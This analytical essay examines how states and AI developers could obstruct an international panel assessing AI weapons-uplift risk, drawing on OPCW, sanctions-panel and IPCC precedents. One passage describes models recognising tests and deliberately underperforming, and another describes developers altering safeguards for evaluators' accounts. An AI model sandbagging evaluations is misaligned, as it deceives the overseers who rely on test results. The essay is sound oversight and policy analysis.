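Russia said that naming the guilty party "goes beyond the mandate of the OPCW", as AOL (2018) reported. It also argued that the change amounted to an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a single member can block by voting against it. The objection was reasonable because the Convention does not mention a team to identify attackers. But its rules on investigating alleged use already required inspectors to report anything that might identify the origin of the weapons. A weapon's origin is not quite the same as its user's identity, but identifying the user fits the purpose of a treaty that bans chemical weapons, so the British reading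 seems better.

The IIT began work in June 2019 and has issued five reports.

| Report | Attack | Who the IIT held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Three attacks at Ltamenah, March 2017 | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Islamic State group |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Syrian air force |

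The IIT has covered seven attacks in about six and a half years. By spring 2024 the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use in 20 incidents, a few of which the earlier UN inquiry had dealt with. The IIT is thorough but slow, partly because the Assad government refused to cooperate. A majority of member states had created the team over Syria's objection, but they could not get it into the country. The OPCW reports that a member of the team first entered Syria in February 2025, after Assad had fallen. Ahram Online's *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack* reports that the investigation of Kafr Zeita was the first with which Syria cooperated.

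Even so, the IIT has an advantage over the MSMT because it belongs to an organisation that includes Russia, China and nearly every other state, and its staff may not take instructions from governments. MSMT members, however, can share secrets without worrying that Russia will see them.

### Rules that make a panel harder to stop

If the Security Council had set no end date when it created the North Korea panel in 2009, Russia would have needed a new resolution to close it, and the United States could have vetoed that. The IIT has no end date, and its latest report, OPCW (2026), was still issued under the 2018 decision. But an open-ended mandate can outlast its purpose. The Council did not close UNMOVIC, the Iraq inspectorate, until June 2007, more than four years after its inspectors had left Iraq. Russia and China might also have refused to create an open-ended panel.

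Majority voting made the IIT possible, but states that lose a vote can still withhold agreement elsewhere. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that a November 2018 conference to review the Chemical Weapons Convention ended without a final document because members could not agree on wording about Syria and attribution. The OPCW could continue without that document, but losing states could do more harm to a body that needed their money or permission to enter their territory.

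Holds on experts would be less useful if someone else could fill the seats after a deadline. UN sanctions committees have no such rule for experts, although the Security Council's president stands in when a committee has no chair. International arbitration offers a better model. When the Philippines brought a case against China over the South China Sea in 2013, China refused to appoint an arbitrator. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the president of the convention's tribunal appointed one on China's behalf, and the case went ahead. The president was Japanese, and China later used this to argue that the arbitrators were biased. It also rejected their ruling, which mostly favoured the Philippines. A default appointment can keep a panel working, but the government it bypasses will probably attack whoever makes it.

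Setting compulsory contributions for several years at a time would give opponents fewer chances to fight over the budget. The OPCW moved from annual to two-year budgets in 2022. Longer budgets do not make governments pay on time, and unpaid UN dues have shown how much damage one large debtor can do. A reserve equal to a year's spending would help, but members would have to pay for it in advance. They would also find it harder to cut a wasteful programme between budgets.

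Experts who disagree with a finding should be able to publish their reasons. At the OPCW, the leaked dissents over Douma probably did more harm than published ones would have. Judges at the International Court of Justice can attach dissenting opinions to a judgment, and the North Korea panel's 2021 footnotes were a limited version of this. A hostile government will quote any dissent and may press its own expert to write one. Requiring dissenters to give reasons and cite evidence would help readers recognise a purely political objection.

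A panel also needs to keep evidence where the government under investigation cannot reach it. Syria kept custody of the two cylinders from Douma, and both were later lost. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, created a body in Geneva to collect and preserve evidence of crimes in Syria for future trials. The vote was 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions. Russia said the Assembly had exceeded its powers. The 2018 OPCW decision required staff to preserve information and share it with this body. An archive like this is an obvious target for spies, and it costs money for years after an investigation ends. It also cannot protect objects that investigators could not collect.

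The North Korea panel gave companies and governments a right of reply before naming them, and the MSMT has kept the practice. For its third report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), it notified 35 countries in advance and printed replies that contained substantial new information. Advance notice can catch mistakes and gives governments a chance to act before publication. But many governments do not answer. The Diplomat (2024) notes that only five of the 18 states that had recorded apparently banned trade with North Korea replied to the panel's questions. Advance notice also gives smugglers time to move money or close a company. A short deadline would limit this, as long as a government that replies cannot also demand that the finding be removed.

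After publication, a body should have to answer a reported error by a fixed date. The IPCC created an error procedure after its poor response to the mistake about Himalayan glaciers. American agencies go further under the Data Quality Act and usually promise a decision within 60 or 90 days. The Competitive Enterprise Institute used the law in 2003 to attack a national climate assessment. It dropped its lawsuit after the White House agreed to state that the assessment had not been reviewed under the law. Critics can therefore use a correction procedure to cast doubt on a whole report without proving a particular error. A body could reduce this risk by accepting only complaints that identify a specific statement and offer evidence against it.

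### Why powerful states may refuse to join

Powerful governments have the most to lose from these rules because they are the ones that can now stop a panel. When the UN was founded in 1945, the future permanent members of the Security Council made the veto a condition of joining. Many smaller countries objected but accepted it because an organisation without the United States or the Soviet Union would have been much weaker.

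In 1998, governments voted 120 to 7 to create the International Criminal Court, with a prosecutor whom no single state could block. The United States voted against it, fearing prosecutions of its soldiers, and has since imposed sanctions on court officials. China never joined, and Russia signed the treaty but did not ratify it. The court still issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, but it depends on other governments to arrest him.

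Powerful states will sometimes accept a body without a veto, as the United States, Russia and China did when they joined the OPCW in 1997. Each wanted the others to destroy their chemical weapons, and the Convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. The OPCW had no team to identify attackers at that time. In 2018 a majority outvoted Russia and gave the organisation the power to identify them, which led to the creation of the IIT. A government that remembers this may ask for a guarantee that a new body's powers will never grow without its consent, which would have prevented the IIT's creation.

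Supporters of a new body can start without the reluctant states, as the MSMT's members did, and hope that they join later. But the body then loses those states' evidence and criticism, and its findings are easier to dismiss as one side's view. Alternatively, supporters can offer the reluctant states a seat, a right of reply and published dissent, but no veto. A government is more likely to accept this if it expects the body to investigate mainly other countries. Russia voted for the North Korea panel in 2009, when it was worried about North Korea's nuclear tests and was not importing North Korean ammunition.

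## How a panel on AI weapons risk could be attacked

No international panel checks national assessments of whether AI systems help people build weapons. But the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the expert group that writes the International AI Safety Report both assess AI more broadly. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members and declined to back the latest safety report.

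### What has happened to AI expert bodies so far

The UN General Assembly created its panel on 26 August 2025 to review existing research on AI and report every year. It did so by consensus, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The United States could have forced a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, it demanded one at the same meeting on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against that text.

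By February 2026 the American position had hardened, and the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the 40 members the Secretary-General had proposed. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, reports that she also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and called the selection of members "non-transparent".

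The charge of overreach is weak, because the panel cannot make rules and only summarises research. The worry about authoritarian influence is easier to understand, since the panel has two Chinese members and one Russian. But the United States also has two, and no country can have more. The complaint about selection has some basis. The UN published its criteria and said more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries had applied, but its public account does not explain why it chose these 40.

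Ukraine objected specifically to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, saying that his close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, might be a conflict of interest. It abstained but supported the panel's creation. The United States opposed the whole panel, and the UN's summary of the meeting does not record it naming any member as unsuitable.

Other weaknesses come from how governments designed the panel. A former negotiator for the developing countries writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his side wanted governments to have some say in running the panel and more say in nominations. Rich countries refused any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague resolution that did not say how the panel would adopt its working rules.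 The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended working arrangements during the talks. After the appointments, Britain asked the members to agree and publish how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's report still did not explain how members had settled disagreements. The report names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, but gives no amounts or conditions. Members must disclose their interests, but the report does not publish their declarations. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the UN advisory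 body that proposed the panel, so the criticism came from someone who wanted the panel to succeed.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) said that AI was lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remained "poorly understood". The panel's mandate covers only non-military matters, which it interprets as excluding chemical and biological misuse that concerns the military. A government could attack a future finding by arguing that anything about weapons is military and therefore outside the mandate. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, said it had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That requirement makes the text harder to attack, but it also favours findings that are already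 widely known.

The International AI Safety Report has a different structure. Governments commissioned it after a summit in Britain in 2023, and the UK AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published on 3 February 2026, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, the European Union and the OECD, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The nominees comment on drafts, but governments do not approve the text. *Time* magazine reported that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back this one. The contributors listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still include researchers at American institutions, such as the University of California, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment.

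| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Summit of governments, 2023 |
| Experts | 40 members with three-year terms | More than 100 contributors |
| Secretariat | Coordinated by the UN's office for digital technologies | UK AI Security Institute |
| Governments' role in the text | No approval | Nominees comment but do not approve |
| American position in February 2026 | Voted against the members | Declined to back the report |

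The two bodies are less independent of each other than the table suggests. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel's first report cites the safety report several times. If a critic found a serious error in the safety report or a conflict of interest involving Bengio, it would damage the credibility of both bodies.

Governments remained divided on AI despite the UN panel's large majority in February. In September the United States told the Security Council that it opposed global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on how to manage AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*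 (2026)). He also proposed making national assessments comparable (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). A weapons-risk panel would need comparable assessments before it could check one country's work against another's.

Two days later a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. The United States and the European Union objected, and 47 states abstained, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) gives 42 abstentions and quotes a Russian diplomat who said Western governments disliked the resolution's calls to share AI technology and prevent monopolies. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December. The resolution did not concern the panel, but the vote shows that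 the governments that had jointly appointed the panel's members disagreed on other AI policy.

The UN panel was still operating in December 2026 despite American opposition. Its next annual report is due in May 2027, and its members' terms run until February 2029. It has not made a finding against a particular government, so nobody has yet had a strong reason to attack one of its conclusions.

### Why AI findings are easy to dispute

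A panel on weapons risk would have to keep much of its evidence secret. A full account of an uplift test would show which questions the AI system answered well and where it helped people past a difficult step, and a would-be attacker could use this. Publication can also ruin a test. AI models learn from text on the internet, so a later model may have memorized any questions and answers published there. The UN panel notes that testers increasingly keep their questions private for this reason.

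The companies that build AI systems control much of the remaining evidence. According to the UN panel, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. When a panel cannot publish its evidence, most readers cannot tell whether it is withholding dangerous details, protecting a company's trade secrets or hiding the panel's own weak reasoning.

Results also depend heavily on how testers set up a model. The UN panel cites research on political persuasion in which extra training made AI up to 51 per cent more persuasive and different instructions added another 27 per cent. Weapons-risk testers face similar choices, including whether to leave the model's safeguards on, how long to give the participants, and which other tools to allow. Two competent teams could therefore get quite different results from the same model without either making a mistake.

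Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. A model could then underperform, either because its developer told it to or because of behaviour it had learned. A low score therefore does not prove that a model is safe. But a critic could use this to dismiss every reassuring result, which would make the claim of danger impossible to disprove. The panel would need specific evidence that a model had underperformed, such as much better results when testers disguised the test.

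AI models go out of date quickly. On CyberGym, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce known software flaws, the UN panel reports a best score of 83.1 per cent for restricted 2026 models, compared with 66.6 per cent for the previous generation and a best score of 22.6 per cent a year earlier. If a review takes a year, the government it criticises can accurately reply that the panel tested an old model. This reply is often misleading, because newer models are usually more capable, but the panel would have no data on the newer model to show that.

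Finally, the people who know these systems best often have ties to the companies that make them. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models that year, those in China 35, and those in all other countries 13. Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Excluding everyone with such ties would deprive a panel of valuable expertise, but including them would make it easy for critics to attack.

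### A trial that both sides can quote

A government could easily quote selectively from the best available experiment on biological uplift. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

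These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, it would have had the higher success rate. A standard calculation suggests that a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent. This trial had fewer than a quarter as many in each group, so it could easily have missed a large effect.

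The researchers also pooled results from the separate tasks. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect. This analysis was post hoc, meaning it was not the main comparison planned in advance, and researchers who try several analyses can find a promising pattern by chance. But it used more of the data than a comparison based on nine successful people.

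| What a government might say | What the trial supports |
|---|---|
| "Novices did worse with AI" | True for the core sequence, but the groups differed by one success |
| "AI gives novices no uplift" | The trial found no clear difference but could have missed a doubling |
| "AI makes novices 40 per cent more successful" | This is the central estimate for a typical task, and the range includes no effect |
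| "AI could make novices 2.6 times as successful" | This is the top of the range, and the bottom is a fall of about a quarter |

A government with a large AI industry would probably prefer the first two claims, a government that wanted to restrict a rival's models would prefer the last two, and each could cite a real number. A panel could make this harder by putting the result and its limits in the same sentence, for example: "In a trial of 153 novices using mid-2025 models, four people with AI and five without completed the core tasks, too few to show whether AI helped." It could then give the 1.4 estimate with its range in a second sentence and explain that it came from a later analysis.

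The panel should also avoid describing the trial as evidence that AI is safe, or applying its results to models released later. The safety report says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The report's statement and the trial's results can both be correct, because a test that fails to rule out such help does not show that the models provide it.

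### An invented case

The following case is hypothetical, and the reactions in it are inferred from how governments have treated other panels.

State A is a permanent member of the Security Council and home to a leading AI company. Its national testing institute gives 100 novices access to the company's newest model, gives another 100 only the internet, and asks them all to complete harmless laboratory tasks that need some of the same skills as weapons work. Eight people succeed with AI and seven without it. The institute reports no serious uplift.

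An international panel reviews the assessment and notices that the model's safeguards had blocked many of the participants' questions. People outside the company had already found ways around those safeguards. The panel asks a laboratory in another country to repeat the trial with the safeguards turned off. With AI, 22 out of 100 people succeed, compared with 7 out of 100 without it, so the AI group is about three times as likely to succeed, with a plausible range of roughly 1.4 to 7. The panel concludes that State A's assessment missed serious uplift, and it sends State A the draft for comment.

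State A can fairly argue that testing the model with its safeguards on is closer to what most users would experience, while testing with them off measures what the model can do. The panel should therefore report both results and say how much skill it takes to get around the safeguards. But State A may also fear that other governments will ban the model, or that its company will fall behind a competitor while making changes.

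### Cutting off money and models

Suppose State A pays $6 million of the panel's $20 million annual budget and announces a review of the payment, citing waste. Other governments might cover any gap, as they did when the United States stopped paying the IPCC in 2017, but they did not in 2025. An uplift trial needs laboratories, volunteers and computing power, so the panel could not keep going on unpaid work and travel money as IPCC authors can.

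The panel would probably see signs of trouble before it ran out of money. The IPCC's *Fundraising for TRF* shows that its secretariat had frozen a vacant post and reduced staff travel well before it expected to run out. On a weapons-risk panel, the first sign might be a donor paying late for the first time, or agreeing to pay only for work on other countries' models. Tucker and colleagues recommend that donors to the UN panel put their money into a common pool, so that no government's payment is tied to a particular report. A weapons-risk panel could combine a pool with payments fixed for several years and a cap on any one donor's share, though a cap might reduce its budget.

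Losing access to models would hurt the panel more than losing money. If State A's company refuses to let the panel test its next model, no other donor can supply a replacement. State A could also order the company to refuse. Tucker and colleagues report that in June 2026 a US export-control order forced the AI company Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. They criticise the order for resting on executive discretion, but do not suggest that it was meant to obstruct testing. Still, the order shows that a government can quickly cut off foreign access to a model made by one of its companies.

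The best protection would be an agreement on access that State A and the company sign before anyone knows the results. It could cover every major model for three years and require the company to keep a copy of each version the panel tests. If the company later refused access, the panel would list the model as "not independently assessed" and give the date of the refusal. This listing might make foreign governments and customers hesitate to use the model, though it would not force the company to cooperate.

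The panel needs no such agreement for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once the panel has a copy, neither the developer nor State A can take it back. This makes these models easier to check, but the developer also cannot repair a dangerous one after people have copied it.

State A might also try to delay the report, as some governments have done at the IPCC. In October 2026, ministers from 35 countries protested that a late IPCC assessment would separate climate policy from the evidence, according to ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). A year's delay could damage an AI report more than a climate report, because the company might have replaced the model by then. A request for more time to check technical details can be reasonable, so the panel should allow one extension and then publish on a fixed date, with State A's reply attached.

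### Discrediting the finding

State A can also let the panel publish and then try to convince people that the finding is wrong. Its easiest argument is that the panel has something to hide. It can demand the complete trial records, knowing that the panel cannot release them safely, and present the refusal as proof that the panel's case is weak. The OPCW gave its critics a similar opportunity when it withheld its engineering studies of Douma.

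State A might also argue that the laboratory tasks were too different from real weapons work. That is a fair objection, but its own institute considered the same tasks good enough to support a reassuring conclusion. Or State A might say that the company has since improved the safeguards. That could well be true, and State A could demonstrate it by letting the panel repeat the test. If it refused, other governments would have good reason to doubt the claim.

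State A might also attack the experts. Suppose one of the panel's twelve members once worked for a competitor of the company. If she declared this before the review began and took no part in the decision, State A would have little to complain about. If a newspaper discovered her past job after publication, the trial results would be no less accurate, but the panel would spend weeks explaining why nobody knew. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish itemised declarations of interests and set up a committee that can make members step aside. A weapons-risk panel would need both from the start.

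State A would benefit most from finding a real mistake, as the IPCC's critics did with the wrong date for the Himalayan glaciers. In the uplift trial, someone might have recorded a participant's result in the wrong group. Moving one person would barely change a comparison of 22 with seven. The panel should still correct the record quickly and show the new calculation, because a critic who finds the error first will probably not mention how little it matters to the result.

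An early sign of a campaign would be that State A's officials talk mainly about the panel's secrecy and membership and avoid the result. Another would be a new committee of scientists, chosen by State A, that promises an independent review within a few weeks. The US government recently filled its Climate Working Group with experts who already agreed with it. But a second review can also be sincere, and the panel should cooperate if the reviewers hold different views and publish their method before seeing the data.

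The panel's most useful protection is to publish its test plan before the trial starts. The plan would state how many people will take part, whether the safeguards will be on and what difference would count as serious. Critics could then not accuse the panel of choosing the definition of "serious" to suit the result. The panel would keep dangerous details in a sealed annex. A few outside scientists with security clearance, including one chosen by State A, could examine the annex and each publish a short opinion on whether it supports the finding. State A's scientist might be under pressure to disagree, but readers could see whether the others disagreed too.

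### A rival state inside the panel

State B has its own AI industry and competes with State A. It may want the panel to help it copy State A's technology, to declare State A's models dangerous, or both. It can try to do this through an expert on the panel, through staff it lends to the laboratory, or by hacking the panel's computers.

The most valuable secret is a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission. An uplift trial doesn't normally require the panel to have the weights, because participants only need to ask questions and receive answers. But the UN panel describes a method that uses a model's internal activity to judge whether it is being honest, and outside testers would need deeper access to use it. That access would give the panel better evidence but weaken security. Even without the weights,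 a list of questions that get past the safeguards would help spies and terrorists.

State A would have reasonable grounds to limit what the panel can take away, because the United States spied through UNSCOM and Russia ran an operation against the OPCW's networks. The American objection to bodies that authoritarian states might influence reflects the same fear of leaks, though the UN panel works from existing research and holds far fewer secrets.

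Inspectors could work in a secure room in State A, where they could test the model but not copy it. The panel would send in its questions and take out only the answers it needed for its finding. Security staff from State A and a neutral country would check those answers before they left the room. State A might use these checks to remove embarrassing results, so disagreements should go to a small group of judges from other countries who have security clearance. If State A rejected even this arrangement, its security argument would look much weaker.

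State B's expert could also push for wording that exaggerates an adverse finding. The expert might press for "the model enables terrorists to make biological weapons" when the trial supports only "serious uplift under laboratory conditions". The North Korea panel's reports had the opposite problem, because they were weakened by the deletion of findings. A rule that requires two-thirds of the experts to support a finding would help with both problems, because neither State A's expert nor State B's could decide the wording alone.

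Experts should step aside from cases involving their own country or its direct competitors. If only State A's expert stepped aside from a case about State A, an expert from its competitor, State B, could still take part, although both states had an interest in the result. Because most leading models come from the United States and China, this rule would exclude many of the people who know the technology best. The panel could manage without some of them, since checking an uplift trial also takes biologists, statisticians and specialists in experimental design, and many countries have such experts.

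An expert who keeps asking for information that cannot affect the conclusion may be spying, for example by asking how the company trained its model when the dispute is about the number of participants. If a draft appears in State B's newspapers before State A has had a chance to reply, State B may be trying to influence the wording. Neither would prove that State B was responsible, because the expert might just be curious, and State A might have leaked the draft itself to embarrass the panel.

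### A developer inside the panel

The company in State A could capture the panel without help from its government. The company owns the model, knows more about it than anyone else, and can offer free computing power, technical staff and well-paid jobs. It may also sincerely believe that the panel has misunderstood its product.

The company might first ask to review the report for confidential information. This is reasonable, because the panel could accidentally publish a trade secret or a way around the safeguards. But if the company alone decides what counts as confidential, it can remove the most damaging evidence. The 2018 North Korea report showed how material can be moved from the open text into a secret appendix without anyone saying it is false. The panel should let the company mark sensitive passages and correct factual errors, then make the final decision itself and publish how many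 passages it removed at the company's request.

The company could also influence the test by sending the panel a more restricted version of the model than the one it sells, or by changing the safeguards for the panel's accounts. Volkswagen did something comparable when it sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The panel could check for this by buying access through ordinary accounts, which the company could not easily recognise, and comparing the answers. It could not do this with an unreleased model.

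The influence of future jobs is harder to detect. An expert who hopes to work for a company under review may choose milder words without being asked. The panel could ban members, for two years after they leave, from taking money from any company they had reviewed. Some good candidates would then refuse to join, since AI companies pay far more than the UN. A shorter ban, with a requirement to publish all later jobs, might be a sensible compromise.

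The sanctions monitors who replaced the North Korea panel are a mild precedent. They took companies' help with their report on cyber theft and did not assess individual companies' compliance, which may have been a reasonable trade for the data. The equivalent on a weapons-risk panel would be reports that gradually stop naming models, or a company that gives access only to testers who have praised it. The UN panel relies on developers' evidence for some claims about what AI can do, though it warns that developers design many of the safety tests. It has little choice at present, but it could state for each result whether anyone outside the company has confirmed it.

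State A and its company may have different interests. A government worried about biological attacks might welcome a finding that gives it a reason to regulate the company. The company might welcome international testing if it expected a competitor to do worse. The panel should therefore not assume that every criticism from the company comes from its government, and should give each a separate right of reply.

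### Where the earlier cases are a poor guide

Factual disputes about an AI test should be easier to settle than disputes about a chemical attack, because the test can be repeated. Investigators could not recreate the scene at Douma, but another laboratory can repeat an AI trial years later, although the results will vary because different people take part. This is possible only if the company keeps an exact copy of the version tested.

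AI findings are harder to defend in another respect, because the OPCW investigated attacks that had already killed people, while a weapons-risk panel would estimate what someone might do in future. If the company improves its safeguards after the report and no attack follows, the panel's supporters will say the warning worked, and State A will say there was never any danger. Both explanations fit the absence of an attack, so the panel cannot rely on later events to show that it was right.

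Iran had a binding agreement with the nuclear inspectors, so when it refused them access, they could report a breach. No current treaty requires a government to let foreigners test an AI company's models for weapons risk. Unless State A had signed a new treaty requiring this, it could turn the panel away without breaking any international rule, and the panel could report only that it had been unable to check the models.

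The Security Council could impose UNSCOM's inspections on Iraq after Iraq lost a war, but nobody could impose inspections on State A, which has a veto. The United States and China have the most advanced AI companies and permanent seats on the Council, so a panel created by the Council would depend every year on the governments it was most likely to criticise. A panel created by the General Assembly would avoid the veto, as the UN's AI panel does, but it could not compel anyone to cooperate.

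Private companies hold the main evidence in AI, whereas governments controlled most of the evidence in the sanctions and weapons cases. A company might therefore cooperate with the panel against its government's wishes to reassure foreign customers, or a government might force an unwilling company to open its systems. The panel can also lose access because of a commercial decision, even when every government supports its work.
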